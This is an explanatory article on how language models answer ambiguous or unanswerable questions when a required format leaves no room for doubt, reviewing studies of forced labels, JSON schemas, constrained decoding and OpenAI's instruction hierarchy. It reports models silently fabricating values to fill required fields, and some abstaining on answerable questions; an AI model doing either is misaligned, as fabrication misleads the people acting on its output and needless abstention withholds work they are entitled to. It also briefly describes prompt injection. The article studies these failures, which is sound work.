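# How AI assistants should answer ambiguous questions when the required format leaves no room to say so

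## What is the conflict, and what can an assistant do about it?

In conversation, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can say that it is unsure. Developers also build the large language models behind these assistants into other software, where they often impose a format constraint, which requires the answer to take a fixed form such as one word, one label from a list, or a JSON object (data written as text, with named fields and their values). The fixed form lets ordinary code read the answer, but it may leave no room to express doubt. This creates a conflict when the question, as worded, has no single right answer.

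Suppose a customer writes to a software company, "I was charged for a plan I can't log in to." A program passes the message to a model and accepts exactly one label in return, "billing" or "technical", which decides which team gets the ticket. The message is about both a charge and a failed login. When the company shows it to trained annotators, 55% choose "billing" and 45% choose "technical".

Some real systems impose this kind of format. *RAILS* (2026), a paper on sorting large collections of text with language models, includes a prompt for an internal customer support system. The prompt requires exactly one label for every ticket and tells the model to assign a topic label when in doubt. It allows a "noise" label only for automated messages, empty tickets and gibberish, so the model must still assign a topic to a vague request.

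Up to three parties have a stake in the label. The developer writes the prompt and fixes the list of labels. The user, here the customer, writes the message and may not know that a model will read it. The downstream reader acts on the result, and could be a support agent who opens the queue, a manager who counts billing complaints each month, or another program. One person can fill all three roles in a chat window, but in the ticket system the parties have probably never met. The customer knows what they want but has never seen the labels, the developer knows what the labels are for but has not read this ticket, and the downstream reader gets only one word. Even "the developer" may be several people, since Usman (2026) remarks in *PhantomFill*, a study of how models fill in forms, that different teams configure the prompts and the formats.

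No single label can agree with more than 55 of every 100 annotators on this ticket, but the split does not show why they disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting judgments. Under forced choice, an annotator picks one option, while under "response set" elicitation, the annotator marks every reasonable option. Two different groups could produce the same 55–45 split under forced choice. In one, 55 annotators think only "billing" is right and 45 think only "technical" is. In the other, all 100 think both labels fit, and a slight majority picks whichever topic the customer mentioned first. Guerdan and colleagues call a task like this underspecified because it has more reasonable sets of answers (billing, technical, both) than options. A third option would fix this if annotators were told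 to use it whenever both labels fit.

Some of the split might also be error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, from disagreement inherent in the task. Better instructions can remove the noise but not the inherent disagreement.

### Four sources of doubt

A model's doubt about a label can come from the question, from the input, from the label or from the model itself.

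An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different answers. A customer who writes "My account is off" may mean that the balance is wrong or that the login no longer works. Philosophers of language often use "ambiguous" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) entry reserves the term for expressions with more than one meaning, which excludes phrases like "one of my sisters", whose meaning is clear although it leaves open which sister. The distinction matters little to someone choosing a label, since in both cases the writer can say what they meant.

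Evidence is missing when the question is clear but the input does not contain the answer. Usman built twenty support tickets that list the call length, the priority and the number of earlier contacts. The message body contains only a note that nobody transcribed the call. If a form asks for the customer's mood, nobody can answer it from the ticket.

In a borderline case, informed people know the facts and agree on what the question means, but disagree about whether the label applies. For example, "The checkout page froze and charged me twice" describes a software fault that is itself a wrong charge. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard example of whether an elevator is a vehicle, which people answer differently from one another and from their own earlier answers. It also quotes the mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1907 called such questions "badly put, if one requires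 a yes or no answer."

Asking users what they meant won't settle a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry explains that a speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but cannot resolve a borderline case that way. The entry distinguishes relative borderline cases, where the question has an answer that the available methods can't find but a better test might, from absolute ones, where the question itself is incomplete and no inquiry will help. The customer who was charged twice when the page froze could answer any number of questions without making the complaint purely about billing or purely about the page. The company can still adopt a rule that sends every wrong charge to billing. That rule draws a new boundary, and the company would judge it by whether it is simple and useful.

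A model can also be unsure because it lacks knowledge, even when the question is clear and the ticket contains enough information. Suppose a customer writes "I get error 4012 at checkout", and the company's manual lists 4012 as an expired card. A trained employee would choose "billing" at once, but the model doesn't know the code.

These differences matter because they call for different remedies. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how well uncertainty measures handle different kinds of doubt, pairs a lack of knowledge with abstaining or looking up the answer, and an ambiguous input with asking the user. It also covers cases that only look like doubt because several answers are correct. A model asked to "name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" may split its probability between two names, and either is correct. The login ticket is the same kind of case if the developer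 would be content to see it in either queue, and the assistant then doesn't need to warn anyone.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, built a benchmark that similarly matches remedies to sources of uncertainty: fetch more documents when documents are lacking, reason longer when the problem is too hard, and ask for clarification when the query is unclear. The models they tested, which are now old, often chose the wrong remedy. The best of the six identified the source of uncertainty in about 55% of cases. Llama-3-70B classified almost every query as ambiguous, so it caught 97% of the ambiguous queries but only 2% of those beyond its ability. Given a clear request for the best yoga class in New York and an irrelevant document about classes in London, a model making this mistake might ask whether the user meant London.

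One way to identify the source of a model's uncertainty is to clarify the question and see how much the uncertainty falls. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that uncertainty fell most after clarification when ambiguity had caused it, and least when the model lacked knowledge.

The login ticket is ambiguous for several reasons. "Which label?" could mean what the customer is complaining about or which team has to act first, and those readings can lead to different labels. The customer's account record, which the model does not have, might show that the payment went through but the plan never activated. Even with that record, two experienced agents could disagree about the label.

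### Three strengths of constraint

How much freedom the model has left depends on how the developer enforces the format. The weakest method is a request in the prompt, such as "Answer with one word, billing or technical." *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions, examples and reminders make the right form more likely but don't guarantee it. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that an older GPT-4 model matched complicated schemas less than 40% of the time. A schema is a machine-readable description of an output's required fields and the values each may take. A newer model, which OpenAI had trained to understand schemas, reached 93%. One label is a much easier target than those schemas, but a model constrained only by the prompt can still write something else.

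Suppose the model would answer the login ticket with "billing" with probability 0.30, "technical" with 0.25 and "both" with 0.45. If the prompt only requests the format, the program gets an answer it cannot use 45% of the time.

A validator is the next step up. It is a piece of code that checks each answer, throws away any that is not on the list, and tries again. OpenAI mentions repeated retries as one of the workarounds that developers had long used. Each attempt here succeeds with probability 0.55, so a label takes 1.8 attempts on average, and about 9% of such tickets would fail three times running. Of the labels that get through, 54.5% are "billing" and 45.5% "technical". The log still holds the rejected answers, so a developer who looks can find out that the model kept returning "both". (This arithmetic assumes that each attempt is a fresh random draw. If the developer has switched randomness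 off, the model returns "both" every time, and retrying is pointless unless the retry changes the prompt.)

Constrained decoding is the strongest of the three. As the model writes, the software blocks every token that would violate the schema. *Structured outputs in vLLM* (2025), by engineers at Red Hat, describes the simplest version, in which the developer supplies a list such as red, blue and green and the output must be one of those words. For JSON, the permitted tokens change as the answer grows. OpenAI's software converts the schema into a grammar and, after every token, works out which tokens the grammar allows next. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of an object but not halfway through a field name.

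The arithmetic at each step is short. Add up the probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. Reddy and colleagues call this sum the feasible mass and write it α. Then set every forbidden token to zero and divide each permitted one by α, so that the total is 1 again. If each label is a single token, α on the login ticket is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, and the result is:

| Answer | Before the mask | After the mask |
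| --- | --- | --- |
| billing | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.545 |
| technical | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.55 = 0.455 |
| both | 0.45 | 0 |

The mask keeps the ratio of "billing" to "technical" at six to five, but it removes the answer to which the model gave the most weight, and no rejected attempt is logged. The program receives the word "billing", just as it would from a model that had given it a probability of 0.99. A low α would show that the mask had removed a lot of the probability, but the program receives only the label. The result resembles the annotators' 55–45 split only because of the numbers chosen for the example. Masking does not make a model's probabilities follow human opinion. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the technique's guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers."

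The mask and the validator give the same proportions for a one-token label, but they can differ for longer answers because the mask checks only the next token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that masking is not, in general, the same as taking the model's own distribution and keeping only the valid outputs. Suppose the two labels are "billing" and "account access". The model starts with "account" 60% of the time and "billing" 40%, but it follows "account" with "access" only a quarter of the time and otherwise writes something off the list. A validator would let through "account access" with weight 0.15 and "billing" with weight 0.40, so "billing" would win 73% of the time. The mask permits both first tokens but forces "access" after "account", so "account access" would win 60% of the time.

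A low α doesn't always mean suppressed doubt, though. Models also put probability on forbidden tokens because they tend to open with "Ok" or a full sentence. Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a JSON field. Under constrained decoding, the model returned 27, an intermediate step, but it returned the correct answer, 14, when it wrote a free draft before filling in the field. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking, which removes invalid outputs and moves their probability to valid ones, can also improve the content of answers as well as their form. In the ticket example, if the 0.45 had been on "Billing issue" instead of "both", the mask would have corrected a trivial slip in a good answer, but it works the same way when it removes real doubt.

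### The possible responses

An assistant facing the login ticket has six broad options, though the developer's choices decide which of them are open.

| Response | On the login ticket | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best guess | `billing` | Nothing beyond the format |
| In-format flag | `unknown`, or `{"label": "billing", "confidence": 0.55}` | A value or field that the developer has provided |
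| Format break | "The customer reports a charge and a failed login, so neither label covers the ticket." | Freedom to write outside the format |
| Structured refusal | `{"status": "cannot_classify", "reason": "charge and login failure in one ticket"}` | The same freedom, and code that recognises the object |
| Flag through another channel | `billing`, plus a separate request for human review | A second channel |
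| Question asked beforehand | "Should a charge for a plan the customer can't open go to billing or technical?" | Someone to reply before the label is due |

A best guess is the most defensible answer, given without comment. It always fits the required format, but the reader cannot tell it from a confident answer.

An in-format flag is any signal of doubt that the format allows. Often it is an escape value, a permitted value such as "unknown" or null that lets the model decline to answer. The program in the example has no escape value, because its only field is a required enum, a field that must hold one value from a closed list. Developers who do offer an escape value may restrict its use. The support-chat prompt in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) allows "unk" when the message gives too little context, but only in extreme cases, which it describes as rare.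 A text field can carry a flag even if nobody planned it. Usman required a customer quote from a call that nobody had transcribed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote in the quote field that no quote was available. But it invented a mood for the required enum beside it, which had no room for a remark.

In a format break, the assistant ignores the required format to explain the problem. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did this on Usman's untranscribed tickets, answering in prose that it could not honestly fill in the fields. A program looking for one of two labels fails on such a reply, even though a person would understand it immediately.

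In Usman's study, Claude Opus 4.8 returned valid JSON in a layout of its own, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman had not planned for this response and calls it a structured refusal. Code can parse it, but can't do anything useful with it unless someone has written the code to expect it. Constrained decoding prevents format breaks, and it also prevents structured refusals unless the developer has put a refusal object into the schema. Commercial interfaces make a separate exception for safety refusals.

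An assistant can give the label in the required format and flag its doubt through another channel. According to *Structured outputs*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, a single request can combine a JSON answer with calls to tools, which are functions that the developer lets the model invoke. A developer could supply a tool that adds a ticket to a list for human review. Red Hat's engineers describe a related method that constrains only part of an output. Only someone who checks the other channel will see the flag, and the manager counting billing complaints may not check it.

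The last option is to ask before answering. Whom to ask depends on where the doubt comes from. The customer can say whether they want a refund or a working login, but that settles only one ticket, while the developer can settle every ticket of that kind by saying where charges for inaccessible plans belong. If the program sends tickets through overnight, neither is there to reply. Models also seldom ask on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they can often recognise an ambiguous query when told to judge whether it is ambiguous, but otherwise do not indicate the ambiguity. It also found that adding retrieved documents to the prompt made them less likely to ask.

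## What do models do when the format has no place for doubt?

Models usually fill in the form anyway. The most direct evidence is PhantomFill, the July 2026 study by Usman that used the untranscribed support tickets. Usman varied the answer format while keeping the input and question fixed, and counted how often thirteen models fabricated, meaning that they gave a concrete value for something the input gives no evidence about.

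### One question in three formats

The main test uses forty made-up social media posts on subjects such as health claims, city policy and parenting. Each post shows engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the replies themselves. The model has to describe how people reacted. It can't infer what the replies said from how many there were, so every definite description is a fabrication. A short program can therefore score the JSON answers without a judge. The twenty support tickets follow the same design.

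Each model answered in three formats:

- two to four sentences of prose;
- JSON with an escape value in every field, either `insufficient_evidence` or null;
- JSON with required fields and no escape value: a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes, and a representative quote.

Usman proposes two measures for comparing models. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of answers in the third format that assert a concrete value for an unanswerable field. The Escape Utilization Rate is one minus the fabrication rate in the second format, so it measures how often a model uses the option not to answer when it has one. An answer that breaks the format counts as a failure to follow the schema, but not as fabrication.

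A model that declined everything would look honest on this test, so Usman also ran two controls, one using posts with three visible replies that all leaned the same way and the other using tickets that included the transcript. GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials with those tickets, so general caution does not explain their refusals elsewhere.

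The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model fabricated a reaction to the posts. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except Opus's two JSON figures, which come from 53. The rows are sorted by the rate in prose, lowest first. All the models except GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
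| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (broke the format in 39 of 53) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (broke the format in all 40) |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
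| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 fabricated an answer once in forty trials when it responded in prose, never when the format included an escape value, and every time when the format had none. In prose, it wrote that there was no reply data, but when it had to fill in the required fields, it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies that did not exist. Ten of the thirteen models fabricated answers in every trial without an escape value.

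Usman concludes that "the form itself causes hallucination", but the table supports this for fewer models than the abstract suggests. Most of the open-weight models fabricated nearly every time even in prose, so required fields could not raise the rate much. Their average fabrication rate is 91% in prose and 100% with required fields. Required fields raised the rate by more than 20 points for only two of the thirteen models, GPT-5.5 and the smaller Gemma, and lowered it for Haiku and Sonnet. The causal claim therefore rests largely on GPT-5.5, where the effect is very clear.

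### Which fields, and which way out

On the tickets, how often GPT-5.5 invented something depended on the field. It made up a value for the required sentiment enum in all 20 trials and added an invented complaint to the list of complaints in 3 of 20. It never invented the customer quote, since that text field could hold its disclaimer. (In the abstract, Usman writes that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard", which these counts contradict.) Given a high priority and three earlier contacts, the model answered "frustrated" for sentiment. A support agent might guess the same but would probably say it was a guess, which the enum doesn't allow.

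The obvious fix is to add an escape value that lets the model decline to answer. This worked for GPT-5.5 and nearly always for Opus, but did little for Sonnet. Usman writes that all nine open-weight models ignored the escape value, but the larger Gemma declined in 16 of 40 trials, so its answer rate was 60%, down from 88% in prose. The smaller Gemma's answer rate rose from 65% to 92%.

Haiku's results are the strangest. It fabricated in 58% of trials when escape values were available, but without them it refused in prose every time. Any parser would catch those refusals, so for this model, adding escape values as a repair replaced a detectable failure with a silent error more than half the time.

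Usman had only asked for JSON in these trials, so every model was free to answer in prose. A further test on five of the open-weight models took that freedom away with constrained decoding. Without an escape value, they fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. With `insufficient_evidence` or null available in every field, they fabricated in 100%. None of them used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. They used it twelve times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. A typical answer gave the sentiment as positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody wrote, and then reported insufficient evidence about the controversy. (Usman's text counts 203 of these trials, while the table adds up to 200.)

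Usman takes this as a sign that the models can produce the escape value but avoid it when using it would mean giving up an answer. But all twelve uses came from two models, nine from Qwen 2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B. The other three models never produced the value and may simply fill fields by default.

Blocking prose changed little, which fits a result from a different task. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models to name one member of a category with many equally good members. Asking for JSON without enforcing a schema reduced the spread of answers by 0.22 bits on a standard measure, and enforcing the schema during decoding reduced it by only another 0.03 bits. The effect is modest, since the most common answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories.

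### When the prompt forbids guessing

Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. When models answered in prose, on an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to zero because it returned null in every field, and Opus mostly declined with or without the instruction. A developer who used a prompt instruction to prevent fabrication could lose that protection when switching to JSON, without seeing an error message.

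This part of the study had only ten trials per model. GPT-5.5 fabricated in all ten, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The instruction clearly didn't stop GPT-5.5 from fabricating, but might have reduced how often it did.

Instructions worked far better in another study. In *PEN-STACK*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three models for quantities in gene-insertion design that only specialised software can compute. Given a plain prompt, the models invented 97% to 100% of the 240 quantities. When coached not to fabricate, two models invented none and the third, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, invented five. It may be easier for a model to withhold a technical figure than a sentiment label, but neither study tested this. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues also caution that the zeros are consistent with a true fabrication rate of up to 1.58%.

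### Three Claude models, three habits

When the format required fields about the posts, Haiku always refused in prose, Sonnet usually made something up, and Opus refused in prose in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in 7. On the untranscribed tickets, none of the three fabricated anything in any format. Given the required form, Haiku and Sonnet each refused in prose in all 20 trials, while Opus returned a structured refusal. Usman calls the structured refusal honesty within the schema, but a validator that checks for the requested fields would still reject it.

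Sonnet invented a crowd's mood in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's. Usman suggests that safety training may treat attributing invented views to one person as a harm, but summing up a crowd as ordinary inference. The ticket form's request for a verbatim quote may also explain the difference, because it makes invention hard to miss. Testing the form without the quote field would help separate the two explanations. Developers can't assume that a model that is careful with one form will be careful with another.

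Usman also argues that resistance comes from training and that size "predicts nothing here". Both claims rest on three Claude models whose sizes the paper does not give and whose training Usman could not examine. Among the open-weight models, only the largest made real use of the escape value.

### How far the findings reach

PhantomFill is the work of one person, and nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models. Its items are synthetic, which is hard to avoid because Usman had to be sure the evidence was absent. A language model scored the prose answers. A second judge agreed with it 93% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was more moderate (a kappa of 0.61), so the prose column is less certain than the other two.

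Usman ran GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through their makers' command-line coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these could only have weakened the effect, but they might just as well include one to follow formats exactly. All four models now have successors. None of the four was tested with constrained decoding, so the study doesn't show what Haiku would put in the sentiment field if it could not write prose.

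The study also measures how models handle missing evidence, not ambiguous wording. A model that labels the login ticket "billing" has some support for its answer, so the label is not a fabrication. For ambiguous questions, the study suggests only that when a form has no place for doubt, a model may fill in the field as if it had none, even if it would have mentioned its doubt in prose.

Other work supports parts of the picture. Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *EviBench*, asked ten models 3,182 questions about products in shopping livestreams, after removing some of the images, video or text, or editing the text to contradict the rest. Every answer was a JSON object with a field for abstaining. On the 668 questions that called for abstention, GPT-5.5 abstained 97% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 91%, while four open models managed between 16% and 56%. That is roughly the gap Usman found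 in the use of escape values. (GPT-5.5 also helped to write the questions, although people checked all of them.)

Shan and colleagues also measured the opposite error, abstaining on answerable questions, which PhantomFill's two headline numbers leave out. The ten models did this on 16% to 33% of those questions. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, but answerable questions were far more common than unanswerable ones, so about 407 of its roughly 1,055 abstentions were unnecessary. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, abstained more often when the evidence was sufficient (26%) than when it wasn't (16%), so an abstention from it made it more likely that the question was answerable.

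Models invent values when they read real documents, just as they do with synthetic ones. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) used models to extract figures from regulatory filings. Models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters found 93% to 100% of the values in the filings, but only 15% to 43% of what they returned was correct. We would expect these results if the models filled every field whether or not the filing contained the answer.

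Changing the format does not affect every judgment, though. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories would sway eight models' decisions to approve or deny a request. The stories had almost no effect, and that effect differed by only 0.2 percentage points between free text and JSON. Those models had a decision to make in either format, whereas PhantomFill's posts contained nothing to decide.

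### Questions with no correct option

A multiple-choice question with only wrong options puts a model in a similar position, except that the model can usually work out the answer. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B." One example offers 1 and 4 as answers to 0 + 0. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum, so it had to break the format to succeed.

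The percentages below come from the sums. The second column gives accuracy when one of the two options was correct, and the other three give the success rate when both were wrong.

| Model | One option correct | Both wrong, with a warning | Both wrong, no hint | Both wrong, told to pick one anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 0.1 | 0 |
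| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 65 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5 | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, preference-trained | 89 | 53 | 16 | 16 |

GPT-4o got every sum right when the correct answer was listed, but almost never pointed out when it was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect a missing answer, but pointed it out only when warned that this might happen.

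A base model has only learned to predict text. Góral and colleagues argue that training it further, to follow instructions or please human raters, can suppress objections. Qwen2-Math fits this argument, since its rate of objecting fell from 99% to 16% after such training. DeepSeekMath-7B's rate also fell, from 92% to 12%, after instruction training, but it rose to 100% after further training on human preferences, so the later training evidently doesn't have to suppress objections.

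Results depend so much on the prompt's wording that no single figure here deserves much trust. Llama objected more often when told to pick an option anyway than when given no hint, which makes little sense as a policy. Its score on one set of the sums was 80% when averaged over six versions of the prompt, instead of 42.5%. Models also did much better when allowed to reason step by step before answering.

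The models objected far more when the options were dangerous as well as wrong. GPT-4o refused to choose in 88% of 50 such scenarios without a hint, and in 68% when told to pick anyway. But the two models tested on medical exam questions whose options were all wrong objected about as rarely as they did to the sums, so a serious subject alone did not make them object more.

People also sometimes pick an answer when none of the options is correct. Fifty volunteers answered 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option, and 14 caught none of the three. The paper's text says that over 80% struggled, but that can't be right. Given those 14 and an average of 2.02 caught out of three, at least 29 of the 50 caught all three.

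Those models date from around 2024, and newer ones still have the problem even when they are allowed to reject every option. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the correct option and told eleven models they could answer "none". They chose a wrong option in 12% to 97.5% of cases, and seven of the eleven did so more than 57% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the fewest false answers on every benchmark in the study, but its rate ranged from 17% on one reading test to 54% on a medical one.

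Models tend to choose "none of the above" less often when the wrong options look plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that models picked it for 93% to 100% of lists made up of random options. The rate was 79% to 88% for questions from HotpotQA, a trivia benchmark, with their original wrong options, and 7% to 37% for lists drawn from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found a similar pattern with photographs. When the other options were plausible, eight models picked a wrong one in 32% to 60% of the questions whose answer was missing, and five of the eight did so more often than they answered "none". Both labels on the login ticket look plausible, so adding "neither" to the list might change less than the developer hopes.

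### True, false or unknown

Some yes/no questions need a third answer. In *Yes, No or IDK*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022) give the sentence "She married a lawyer from New-York" and ask whether she married in New York, which the sentence leaves unclear.

*Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, all now old, on logic problems with the labels "true", "false" and "unknown". The prompt explained each label.

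| Model | Correct when the answer is "unknown" | Correct when the answer is "true" or "false" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 18% |

The models' order in one column is the exact reverse of their order in the other. The models that did best on the unknowable items seem to have answered "unknown" more often overall, rather than being better at judging when that answer was correct.

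Small changes to the prompt strongly affected that tendency. When Ling and colleagues listed the labels without explaining them, GPT-4o's scores changed from 27% and 63% to 70% and 12%. When the prompt suggested that the answer was "unknown", all five models got at least 91% of the unknowable items right and at most 21% of the others. An "unknown" from one of these models could therefore reflect the prompt's wording as easily as the problem itself.

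The study also included multiple-choice questions where no option fit and others where several did. With full instructions, the models correctly handled 5% to 29% of the questions where no option fit, and at most about 3% of those where several did. The login ticket belongs in the latter group if both labels fit.

### Which way a forced yes or no leans

If a question is close to balanced and the model has to answer yes or no, a general bias towards one of those words could decide the answer. Researchers agree that such biases exist but disagree about whether they lean towards yes or no.

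Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reworded questions about legal texts that had two named answers, such as "valid" and "void", as yes/no questions. In English, all five models moved towards "no". GPT-4o chose the second option in 37% of the original questions and said "no" in 63% of the reworded ones. The relative increase ranged from 31% for Llama 3.3 70B to 203% for Mistral. Braun had expected the models to copy the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey puts to them.

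When Braun asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means agreement, four of the five models still answered "no" more often than the original choices would predict, so the models weren't simply disagreeing. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern, however, and all the texts were legal ones.

In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova tested sixteen smaller open-weight models from four families. They counted whichever of "yes" and "no" had the higher probability as the model's answer, so the models had no third option. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so an unbiased model should say "yes" about half the time. On simple questions about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, all four families leaned towards "yes". On questions about briefly described situations, three of the four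 leaned towards "no". Adding two worked examples to the prompt reversed the lean in some families.

These results don't support a general rule that models answer "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some current models lean strongly one way and others lean strongly the other. Braun's English result may come from the particular models and legal tasks tested.

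Part of a model's lean toward "yes" or "no" can be removed. Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than their base versions. They also measured each model's average preference on a sample of questions and subtracted it, which removed nearly all of the bias and raised average accuracy slightly. But this correction assumes that "yes" and "no" are right equally often. If a developer's real questions mostly deserve a "no", the developer would need to know that before applying the correction, or it would add errors.

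On a contested question, a one-word answer can also hide how much a model's answers vary. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two OpenAI models on two classic moral dilemmas, 1,000 times each. Asked whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which sacrifices one person to save several, GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, avoided a clear answer in 26.1% of cases and refused in 1.7%. The reasoning model o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time. Someone who asked each model once could easily get "yes" from both and couldn't tell that only o1-mini gives that answer consistently.

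Models rarely break a one-word format to say that a question needs more context. Only 67 of the 38,010 two-option answers that Braun collected did not start with one of the options, and most of those put the option at the end, after a warning that the answer depended on context. Of 152,788 yes/no answers, 369 did not start with "yes" or "no". Another 7.5% of the two-option answers gave the choice first and then added text, usually an explanation, which would be lost if a program read only the first word.

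### Do formats make answers less accurate?

A separate dispute concerns questions that do have a right answer. It began in 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions weaken reasoning. Usman notes that later work disputed the size of the effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to a lack of room to work, not to JSON itself. GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, solved 60% of a set of hard maths problems when it could reason freely and 51% when it had to return valid JSON, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a long schema in the prompt, it solved 34%. When the developer's settings forced it to answer through a function call, it filled in the call without any visible working and solved 10%. The larger GPT-4o did better when it reasoned first and formatted its answer afterwards than it did with ordinary free-form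 reasoning. On this evidence, developers can recover much of the lost accuracy by leaving room for reasoning before the constrained answer.

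## Do published rules put the format or the expression of doubt first?

OpenAI's published rules mostly put the format first. If a program will read the answer, OpenAI wants the assistant to keep to the required format and proceed with the task, even when the question is somewhat ambiguous. Anthropic lets Claude turn down a request for a one-word answer, but only on complex or contested subjects and only in its chat apps.

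OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. It describes a goal, and OpenAI admits in the document that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. GPT-5.5's habit of inventing a customer's mood to fill a required field is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI wants. Several passages in the October 2025 edition are directly relevant to forced answers.

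### Who outranks whom

The Model Spec settles conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the parties who can give a model instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed the idea as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that the model will read, such as a web page. Models of the time often obeyed these commands as if the developer had written them. The researchers trained a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in third-party text. A forced label creates a conflict of instructions even without an attacker, because the developer wants one word and OpenAI's defaults tell the model to mention its doubts.

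OpenAI now uses five levels of authority. (The API in the table is the interface through which developers' software reaches the model.)

| Level | Who sets it | What can override it | Rules at this level that bear on a forced answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec | Nothing | Follow the letter and spirit of instructions; limit side effects; protect privacy |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in a message to the model | Root rules | None directly |
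| Developer | The developer, through the API | Root and system rules | The required format, when a developer imposes it |
| User | The end user, plus some of OpenAI's defaults | Explicit instructions from the user or anyone above | Do not lie; avoid errors; don't overstep |
| Guideline | OpenAI's softer defaults | Explicit instructions, or context alone | Express uncertainty; ask clarifying questions; go ahead when a program will read the answer |

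The difference between the bottom two levels matters most here. A developer can switch off a user-level default only explicitly, but context is enough to switch off a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The request overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentions swearing.

For the login ticket, the instruction to give exactly one label has developer authority. The customer's message probably has no authority, because OpenAI tells models to treat quoted text as information and not to follow instructions in it. If the customer had added "please tell them it's both problems", the model could use that as evidence about the ticket but would not have to obey it.

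### What OpenAI asks for when a program reads the answer

When a program will read the output, OpenAI wants the model to return exactly the content and format requested, "even if there is some ambiguity in the query". It reserves clarifying questions for conversations with a person.

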